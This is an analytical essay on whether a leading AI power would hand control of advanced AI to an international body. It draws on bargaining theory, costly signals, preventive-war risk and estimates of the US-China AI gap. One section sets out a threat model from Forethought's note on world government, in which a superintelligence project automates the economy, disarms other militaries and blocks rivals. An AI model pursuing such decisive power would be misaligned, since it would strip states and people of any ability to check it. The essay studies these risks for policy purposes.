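Nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely and probably rule out the worst kinds of coercion, but they are much less useful for recovering a lost share of the benefits. No one would believe a government that threatened nuclear war because it had received a new model six months late. In the illustration, nuclear weapons may be a large part of why the former leader can enforce 40, but they won't enable it to enforce 70.

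Hosting the body's data centres gives a state a more practical form of pressure. If half of them are on its soil, it can cut off their electricity or send in the police the same day. The threat is believable because carrying it out would harm the state far less than a war would. The other members know this too, so they may want the chips located elsewhere before they pay for anything.

The former leader would probably also keep some of the technology. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. Barnett is concerned that governments may lose the ability to restrain dangerous AI, but the same facts mean that a former leader could quietly keep a working model, because outsiders can't check that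 it has deleted every copy.

That copy would lose its advantage as the body trained better models. The former leader could train new models too, especially if it kept its engineers. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, after three years the former leader could match its old model with a twenty-seventh of the computing power. But the body would have had the same three years and more chips. If the treaty banned training outside the body, the former leader would also have to work in secret or break the treaty openly.

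Control of chip supply gives a state more leverage. According to Barnett, a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide important inputs such as the lithography machines that print the circuits. Any state that controls one of these steps can stop the body from expanding. The United States would need help to do so, because the essential supplier countries on Forethought's list of founding members are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. An embargo would also take time to have an effect, because the chips already in the data centres would keep working.

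How much these protections weaken the case for refusing depends on how secure they make the leader feel. In a later model, presented in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) find that rulers who feel very secure allow change because it doesn't threaten them. Rulers who face intense competition also allow it, because they are likely to lose power if they don't. Rulers who are fairly secure but still afraid of losing power block it. Foreign threats can make rulers more willing to allow change, as Russia's defeat in the Crimean War did.

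Applied loosely to AI, this suggests that a company whose rivals are a few weeks behind might give up control readily, since it may soon lose its lead anyway. A superpower with a nuclear deterrent, half the data centres and loyal allies in the chip industry might also agree, for the same reason that British landowners accepted railways. A leader with a comfortable lead and little else to protect it would be the most likely to refuse, though a dangerous rival outside the body could change its mind.

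If AI mainly makes countries richer, a nuclear-armed state would probably stay strong enough to defend much of its share. The commitment problem would then be manageable, and a moderate advance payment might compensate for the remaining risk. That conclusion fails if the AI becomes powerful enough to overcome armies, embargoes and police.

### If the body becomes a world government

Forethought takes this possibility seriously in *AGI and World Government*, a work-in-progress note. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AI follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would have the final say where the AI's written principles are unclear and could change those principles. If AI speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could automate more than 99% of the economy,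 disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. Other countries would then have only the power the project chose to give them. Forethought calls these examples speculative and says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long that pace lasts and how much the project needs outsiders.

Whether outsiders could restrain the receiving body also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a single state's project by threatening war or a chip embargo until they received the model weights. A consortium would be harder to restrain because it would have more military power, could contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer hostile states outside. Broad membership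 therefore has a drawback for a former leader, because the states that might have come to its aid would already belong to the body it was complaining about.

In the illustration, the amount that the former leader could enforce would fall from 40 towards zero. The leader would then need at least 70 in advance, and the others could pay up to 100, so a deal would still be possible in principle. But a body that can disarm its members can also take back money, land and chips, so hardly any payment would be safe except benefits the leader had already used up.

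Forethought recommends that the project start under an interim charter, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Waiting is sensible because people will understand the problem better by then and will have AI to help them design a government. But the former leader would have to renegotiate its protection when it had the least to bargain with. It would be safer with permanent terms from the start, if the board could not change them.

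## Why do those behind demand a transfer before the lead becomes decisive?

If the leader kept control and gained a decisive strategic advantage, those behind would be as exposed as the leader would be after giving up control. Today they can withhold chips, close their markets or even attack, but a leader that far ahead could ignore all of these. So they want a share of control while they can still punish a refusal.

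### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy, and call the opposite "trampling". They think restraint serves the United States' own interests, because a frightened rival might start a war, and war with a near equal would badly harm the United States even if it won.

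One obstacle to trusting a promise from the United States is the power shift problem. The promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger than it is now. A financial penalty that would deter it today might be trivial once AI had made the country many times richer. Its present good behaviour is also weak evidence of how it would act then, because other states can still resist it now.

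The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, because governments are replaced and the people in them change their aims. Standard models of signalling leave this out by giving each state a fixed "type", which here means how much it would want to dominate its rivals. Beijing might believe the current US president and still fear the next one, or fear what the same president would want once nobody could resist. No government has ever held that much power, so there is no track record to judge by.

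Private companies build the American frontier models, but that may not reassure anybody. After AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, surpassed human players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's promise about its own models would probably mean little to Beijing unless the US government backed it.

### Four ways to back a promise

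A country can make a promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of "costly signal":

| Signal | When the country pays | Does keeping the promise save it the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
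| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, through a later refund | A deposit that the country forfeits if it breaks its word |

The paper tests these signals in a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the laggard then attacks or waits. If the laggard waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to trample the laggard.

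Suppose each side would lose 20 in an attack. If the leader trampled the laggard, the laggard would lose 100. An aggressive leader would gain 50, but a restrained leader would gain nothing.

Tying hands works only if the leader would lose at least 50 by breaking its pledge. If the damage to its reputation amounts to only 10, an aggressive leader will make the pledge, wait until it has the advantage and then break the pledge for a net gain of 40. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to its reputation could be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a dominant country may not need their cooperation. The leader would probably still lose something, since most governments would rather be rich and admired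 than rule the world as tyrants.

Sunk costs can't show that a leader will be restrained, because an aggressive leader can match any payment a restrained one would make. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because avoiding the attack also lets it collect the 50 from trampling. The payment also gives the leader no reason to hold back afterward, since the money is gone whatever it does next. Installment costs don't give it a reason either, because the leader owes them whether or not it tramples anyone.

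Reducible costs are more promising. A deposit of more than 50 would make trampling a bad bargain, even if nobody were outraged by the broken promise. But a deposit large enough to matter to a country with powerful AI may be larger than any government would agree to today, and a dominant country might take it back from whoever held it in escrow.

A large enough pledge or deposit protects the laggard by making aggression unprofitable, but it usually wouldn't reveal the leader's character, because aggressive and non-aggressive leaders would both offer it. The exception in the game is an aggressive leader so afraid of losing its lead later that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it couldn't use. Such a leader would refuse to make the pledge, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

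Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since no single one is likely to be enough. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. For weapons developed with AI, it could end the waivers that let the Pentagon brief only a few senior members and staff of Congress on some secret programmes. It could also require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter, because a 2014 war powers bill covered only combat operations lasting more than a week, and a first strike with AI might be over much sooner. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might infer that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

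A more ambitious approach is to build limits into AI systems or weapons that could prevent the leader from trampling its rivals, rather than just deter it. But nobody yet knows how to build limits that a rival could trust.

### Why uncertainty helps

In the game, the laggard is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it to trample anyone. And if the rival expects to catch up eventually, restraint needs to last only until then.

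In the example, the laggard loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if it is trampled, so it will wait as long as it thinks the risk of being trampled is below 20%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get one, and an 80% chance that the United States would then trample its rivals. The overall risk is 24%, so the laggard attacks. If pledges and new laws lower the 80% to 60%, the overall risk falls to 18% and it waits. If the laggard were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, it would wait only if it put the chance of the United States then trampling its rivals below 20%.

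Signals too weak to reassure a rival that is certain can still prevent a war with one that is uncertain. But their effect may not last. If AI progress later raises the first two figures to 90% each, the risk rises to 49% even with the same pledges in place. A laggard that waits today may still demand a share of control, because a risk too small to justify war can be large enough to bargain over.

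### What the laggards can threaten

The laggards' bargaining power comes from what they can do to the leader if it refuses. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to bring the United States into an international project:

- **Supplies.** Countries in the chip supply chain could stop selling it AI chips or extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, or could supply China instead.
- **People.** Governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects.
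- **Markets.** They could close their markets to American AI and products related to it.
- **A rival project.** They could build their own AI, on the model of the European aircraft maker Airbus, and threaten to cut corners on safety or sell the model weights to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project.
- **Force.** Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war.

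This leverage is divided among the laggards. The Netherlands and Japan can withhold chipmaking equipment but are very unlikely to bomb an ally's data centres. China can't cut off the most advanced lithography machines, but it has nuclear weapons, a large market and minerals that American industry needs. Forethought suggests that the smaller democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, to increase their bargaining power.

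China has already used some of its leverage. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and imposed tariffs above 100%. China responded by restricting exports of minerals and magnets that American factories depend on. Three months later the administration allowed the sales, as The Japan Times (2025) reports. The reversal came during a wider trade dispute, so China's restrictions may not fully explain it, but it suggests that a country that is behind can win concessions on AI by applying pressure elsewhere.

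Forethought concedes that many of these threats look very unlikely today. It expects them to become more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close and could soon lead to superintelligence, because a country that fell behind would then risk losing all its power. The threats might not need to be very believable if the demands were modest, and Forethought's own proposal would let the United States keep a majority of the votes.

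An embargo works slowly, so the laggards would have to begin it well before the lead became decisive. But they may be willing to accept the losses it causes them only when the danger is obvious, and by then the leader could have enough chips to secure a decisive lead anyway. Attacks and sabotage are more tempting late in the race because they work faster.

### Would a laggard attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to three scenarios for AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

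The second finding means the leader may be more likely to attack than the laggards. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose if others caught up and may have better weapons to stop them. A laggard would have to attack a stronger state because of a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet. The finding gives laggards another reason not to wait, since if the leader reaches AGI first, they may have to fear an attack on their projects as well as a broken promise to share.

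Patell and Guest note that estimates of how likely preventive war is differ dramatically, with Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Governments that believe their survival is at stake might risk even a nuclear war.

The earlier example shows how reasonable people could disagree so widely, because much depends on how well an attack would work and how hard the leader would retaliate. In that example, the laggard would lose 20 by attacking and would certainly stop the leader. If the attack had only a 50% chance of success, the laggard would attack only if it saw at least a 40% risk of being trampled. If retaliation also raised the laggard's loss from 20 to 60, it would not attack even if it were certain that the leader would trample it.

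Covert sabotage is much easier to justify. Suppose the laggard loses only 2 by trying it and has a 25% chance of stopping the leader. Sabotage is then worthwhile once the risk of trampling exceeds 8%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a state that would never bomb a data centre might still try to corrupt a training run or bribe an engineer. Even when war is unlikely, other preventive action (sabotage or coercion to stop a rival from becoming stronger) can be likely.

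### Would China accept second place?

A leader might offer to slow down instead of sharing control. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that such an offer will fail if it preserves the leader's advantage, because China won't agree to any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and that it would give up this threat in exchange for pacing, an agreed limit on the speed of development. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that collaboration was the rational American response to Chinese advances in AI.

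Chinese reactions in September 2026 support their prediction. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) adds that the calls looked in China like an attempt to protect the American lead. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

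Chinese officials also draw their own lesson from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning in Beijing that the superpowers had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Statements in state media are also bargaining moves, and a government that might accept second place in return for enough concessions would have no reason to admit it. It is also unclear whether China is racing for AGI now, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to join a race if Americans keep talking about one.

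A threat could help, because China should accept terms it would otherwise reject if it expects to do badly without a deal. But the threat must involve something China would miss. American chips are the obvious candidate, but China has shown that it can resist pressure over them. The United States lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, but months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sales were final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times. Tariffs have also lost some of their force. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and found new ways to retaliate. The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad may hurt more, because they apply to computing power that Chinese firms do want.

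The United States would also have to convince China that a deal would end the throttling, because otherwise China could slow its own development and still be short of chips. Convincing China may be difficult while Washington is undecided about the purpose of the controls. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicted a middle path. In that case, China could doubt both that the United States would carry out the threat and that it would ever withdraw it.

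Thorbecke (2026) makes the most direct objection in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. She thinks safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". A threat to throttle would seem to confirm a warning she cites from a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, that the talks could become another attempt at containment.

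Thorbecke is probably right about her own goal, that each side learn more about what the other fears and how it manages the danger. Both can gain from that without changing who leads. A deal to slow down or share control directly affects the balance of power, so the two governments can hardly keep power out of the negotiations. Goldstein and Salib's approach is better suited to reaching such a deal, which is harder, but it requires a credible promise to stop throttling as much as a credible threat to start.

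### Two windows that may not overlap

The leader prefers to negotiate once its lead is secure. In a post that sketches two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that cooperation with China on safety is most likely to succeed in the scenario where America has defended its lead in computing power. A leader that followed this reasoning would secure its position before signing an agreement, but the laggards want a transfer before that position is secure.

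A timeline with invented dates shows how this could leave no acceptable date:

1. **Month 0.** The leader is ahead, but the laggards could still stop it by cutting off chips. If it gave up control now, it could not protect its share afterwards.
2. **Month 18.** The leader has enough chips and weapons to withstand anything the laggards can do. Their window closes, because they can no longer punish a refusal.
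3. **Month 24.** The leader has built up enough wealth and defences outside the AI project to feel safe after a handoff. Its window opens.
4. **Month 30.** The leader reaches lock-in. It no longer has anything to fear from the laggards and has little reason left to sign.

The laggards would accept a handoff before month 18, and the leader would offer one between months 24 and 30. The laggards would still gladly take a share of control in month 24, but they can't count on the offer because by then the leader could change its mind without penalty. The leader could just as easily break a treaty signed today that schedules the handoff for month 24. As month 18 approaches, the laggards must either trust the leader or use their leverage while they have it.

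The windows overlap only if the leader's opens before the laggards' closes. Extending the lead may not achieve this. Tighter export controls could make the leader feel safe by month 20 instead of month 24, but they could also make its lead decisive by month 14 instead of month 18, leaving the gap at six months. Slowing AI development would not be enough either. If both dates depend on how capable the AI is, halving the speed would move them to months 36 and 48, doubling the gap to a year.

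Protecting the leader without enlarging its lead would help more. If an advance payment or outside guarantee made a handoff safe for the leader by month 15, the two sides would have three months to act. They could also begin with a smaller transfer, such as a shared veto over a few dangerous uses, which the leader might accept long before it would give up its models.

The laggards could also resist for longer, even after losing the race in chips, if they had nuclear forces that the leader's AI couldn't disable. If they could resist until month 27, they could wait for the leader to feel safe and still have three months in which they could punish a refusal. More pressure on the leader could have a similar effect by making the race more expensive and an early deal more attractive. But threats may also convince the leader that it can't trust the laggards with its AI.

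A pause in development would stop the lead from growing while the two sides talked, but the pause would need enforcement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which each side can still advance in secret. In its main example, the follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, and the two sides have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating.

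By about month 19 of the pause, the monitoring needed costs more than the deal is worth. Cooperation can last until about month 25 if both sides also do verified safety research, and until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no deal works even at the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that a long pause would be hard to sustain. Gan's test case, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", proposes a pause of five years.

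In Gan's model, making the two sides more equal in computing power also has a drawback. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A follower that builds more data centres to improve its bargaining position could therefore make it harder to maintain the pause that allows time for talks.

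## What if the two sides disagree about how decisive the lead is?

Even if a court with its own army could make everyone keep their word, the leader might not hand over control. The leader and the laggards would still have to agree on a division, and they may fail to if they disagree about what would happen without a deal.

### When the claims exceed the total

Suppose advanced AI would be worth 120 in total if the leader hands off control and 100 if it doesn't. The leader thinks its lead is decisive and expects to get 80 by keeping control. The laggards think they can catch up, so they expect to get 45 even if the leader keeps control. A handoff would have to provide 125 to match what both sides expect without one, but it would provide only 120.

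If the leader holds on, the two sides will get only 100 between them. The leader expects the laggards to get 20 of that, but the laggards expect 45, so at least one side must be wrong. If they agreed on any split of the 100, a handoff that added 20 could leave both better off. At 80 and 20, for instance, it could give the leader 90 and the laggards 30. But their estimates differ by 25, which is more than the handoff would add, so it can't give both sides as much as they expect to get without it.

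Political scientists call this mutual optimism. In Fearon's model of war, the bargaining range disappears when the two sides' estimates of who would win differ by more than the combined damage from fighting. If war would do 0.1 of damage to each side, A can put its chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.6, and they can still just about settle. Greater damage leaves room for more disagreement. If both sides came to see the race as more dangerous, so that a handoff added 30 instead of 20, the leader and the laggards could make a deal without changing their minds about the lead.

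### Four combinations of belief

In the example, the leader needs at least 80 if it thinks its lead is decisive and at least 55 if it doesn't. The laggards need at least 20 if they think the lead is decisive and at least 45 if they don't.

| Leader thinks the lead is | Laggards think the lead is | Combined claims | Left over from 120 | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Decisive | 100 | 20 | Preventive action, unless the laggards trust a deal |
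| Decisive | Not decisive | 125 | −5 | Delay |
| Not decisive | Decisive | 75 | 45 | A deal, if the leader takes the laggards' fear seriously |
| Not decisive | Not decisive | 100 | 20 | A deal, but without urgency |

When both sides think the lead is decisive, a deal is possible in principle, but the laggards expect so little from waiting that they may resort to sabotage or force if they doubt the leader's promises. If only the leader thinks so, it will probably carry on without sharing control, since the laggards see no reason to fight. This calm may end if the laggards later decide that the leader was right, and by then they will have less time and fewer ways to resist.

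A bargain is easiest to reach when the leader thinks its lead is modest and the laggards fear it is decisive. The leader would settle for 55 and the laggards for 20, which leaves 45 to share. But such a leader may not understand why the laggards are alarmed, and it could dismiss a serious threat as a bluff. If neither side thinks the lead is decisive, they can split the gains fairly evenly, though both may delay talks because they expect to have plenty of time.

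### Why rivals disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from secrecy, because AI companies use models internally that they haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump, but data on the internal models rule this out. A foreign government that sees only the public models may honestly underestimate how far ahead the leader is.

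The laggards would have good reason to doubt what the leader told them about its strength, because a leader gains by exaggerating its lead when it is bargaining over its share and by playing it down when it fears an attack. Proving that it has an advantage can also destroy that advantage. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders expected an easy victory, while the Japanese military thought its chances were about even. The Japanese could hardly have explained why without revealing how they planned to fight. A state that has found a flaw in its rival's computer networks has the same problem, since the rival will fix the flaw once it sees a demonstration.

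People can also disagree because they have different theories of what AI can do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains widely different forecasts for AGI. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 there would be a version that could do almost any valuable computer task. Karl Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away. Their definitions differ somewhat, but they had much the same public evidence, so two governments could also disagree by decades.

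### Should rivals learn from each other's confidence?

Fearon argued in 1995 that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from private information or from mistakes. A side facing a confident rival should therefore wonder what the rival knows, as a careful buyer would with a stranger eager to sell a share.

Fey and Ramsay proved in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that mutual optimism can't cause a war between rational states if both know the war would be wasteful and it happens only if both choose to fight. Each side can infer from the other's willingness to fight that the other has favorable information about its own strength. Once both have taken this into account, they can't both still expect to do better by fighting than by settling.

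Their proof doesn't cover a handoff, which either side can prevent alone. Suppose only the leader knows whether its lead is decisive, and the laggards think there is a 50% chance that it is. If they offer the leader 80, it will accept in either case, and they will keep 40. If they offer 55, the leader will accept if its lead isn't decisive, leaving them with 65, and refuse if it is, leaving them with 20. The lower offer is worth 42.5 to them on average, so they make it. Both sides are acting rationally, but half the time they lose a deal that both would have preferred. The leader can't solve the problem by announcing that its lead is decisive, because a weaker leader would make the same announcement. The laggards will offer 80 only if they think the chance of a decisive lead is above about 56%.

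*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) drops the assumption that both sides start from the same beliefs. In its model, two states fight over a series of forts, and each begins with its own view of who is likely to win a battle. Talking doesn't resolve the disagreement because each thinks the other is misreading the evidence, but the results of the battles gradually move their estimates close enough for a settlement.

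This probably describes AI better, since no one has ever had a decisive lead in AI, so there is no record to learn from. But the evidence that would settle the disagreement is the outcome of the race, and by the time both sides had seen it, the leader might have no reason left to bargain.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the present lead depend on who measures it. In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind.

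Most other estimates fall between these two. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, looking only at hacking skills, found that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

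In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the top American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios covered the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in carrying out cyberattacks. Asked to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached 28.5.

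Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of about 3% as "the lowest on record". Percentages can mislead because strong models all score near the maximum on easier tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on hard science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on a private software test (44% against 78%) and on abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 12 times those of DeepSeek's model.

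The trend is also in dispute. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

For released models, a lead of roughly four to nine months seems the most reasonable estimate, because the lower figures come mostly from tests that the developer chose or that are nearly saturated. None of these comparisons includes models that companies have not released. The size of the lead could affect whether a treaty is possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a gap of seven months and notes that states' incentives to join may depend sensitively on its size.

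### Is the lead about to grow?

A seven-month lead represents more progress when the pace is faster. If both sides doubled their speed and stayed seven months apart, the gap would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace. If only the leader doubled its speed, the gap would grow to 19 months of old-pace progress within a year.

People who expect a decisive lead usually have something like the second case in mind. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI helps researchers build better AI, which helps them even more, and the first actor to start pulls away from the others. It wouldn't produce a decisive lead if the laggards could copy the leader's models quickly, or if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

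The best public evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR staff study internal data and interview employees for eleven weeks. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck on progress.

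METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main calculation put progress at 1.9 times its former pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

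This range allows for a large, honest disagreement. Suppose the laggards start seven months behind and continue at the old pace for a year. If the leader moves at 1.1 times that pace, the laggards end up about eight months behind, measured in old-pace progress. At 2.9 times, they end up about 30 months behind.

METR saw evidence that might have narrowed the range, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic was in much the same position as the Japanese in 1904, because the details that would convince a rival could also help that rival catch up.

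Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor was above two, although its central estimate was slightly below that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

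Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of its AI progress within two months. In October, it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By late November, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed, or the company may have used the term loosely. A foreign government could cite either account to support what it already believed.

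Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR was more careful, noting, as Chan and Huamani report, that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The evidence makes a growing lead quite plausible, but it covers only one company in detail and doesn't rule out that Chinese developers are accelerating too.

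### Would even a large lead be decisive?

A state with far better AI might still be unable to dictate terms to a state with nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that mutual nuclear vulnerability will persist after AGI. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating that enemy's army. That is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, though its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea. By the same reasoning, AI that made the United States vastly richer wouldn't allow it to conquer China.

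To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or intercept all those that survived. If the rival has 200 weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the leader's chance of destroying them all is only 13%. Even at 99.9% for each weapon, the chance is about 82%.

In practice the attacker wouldn't know these percentages, because it couldn't rehearse the attack. Fearon adds that the rival could deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons inside the attacker's own country. A general could even choose a plan by tossing a coin, and an AI could not predict the result.

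Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also doubts the prospect of quick victories in conventional war. Even the best available plan may be a gamble, as Germany's attack on France was in 1940. In Ukraine, both sides have answered new drones with jamming and netting.

Fearon makes a strong case against the idea that AI would let a leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The case applies less to laggards such as Japan and the Netherlands, which have no nuclear weapons of their own. A nuclear state could also lose markets and influence without facing a threat worth a nuclear war. Countermeasures take time to build, so if AI compressed decades of weapons research into a year or two, a rival might not be able to adapt its forces fast enough. But the leader would face delays too, because it would have to build factories and train people to use the new weapons.

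Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts do. A government may attack because it wrongly believes its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless. Beliefs can also prevent an attack. Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use themselves, or they might doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

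Kreps sees the danger as a long period in which nobody knows how strong anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. Rivals could at least count each other's missiles, but datasets and private code are much harder to observe. She therefore thinks fast, fairly open progress towards AGI could be safer than slow, secret progress.

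Brundage counters that speed is itself dangerous because competing companies cut corners. External testing before a release now often takes days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months. Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed, and competition seems to reduce openness. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but still withheld the evidence most useful to its rivals.

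### Could outside measurement help?

Even inexact measurement could make a deal possible. In the example, the two sides' estimates are 25 apart and a handoff adds 20, so measurement would only have to remove a little more than a fifth of the disagreement.

The effect of an inspection depends on which side changes its mind. If inspectors find that the lead isn't decisive, the leader lowers its claim from 80 to 55, and nobody has a new reason to attack. If they find that it is decisive, the laggards expect only 20 from waiting, down from 45. Suppose sabotage or an attack is worth 30 to them on average. They would have waited before the finding, but now they would rather act. A handoff could still satisfy them, because the leader needs only 80 and could leave them 40. But if they didn't trust the leader's promise, the finding would give them an urgent reason to strike.

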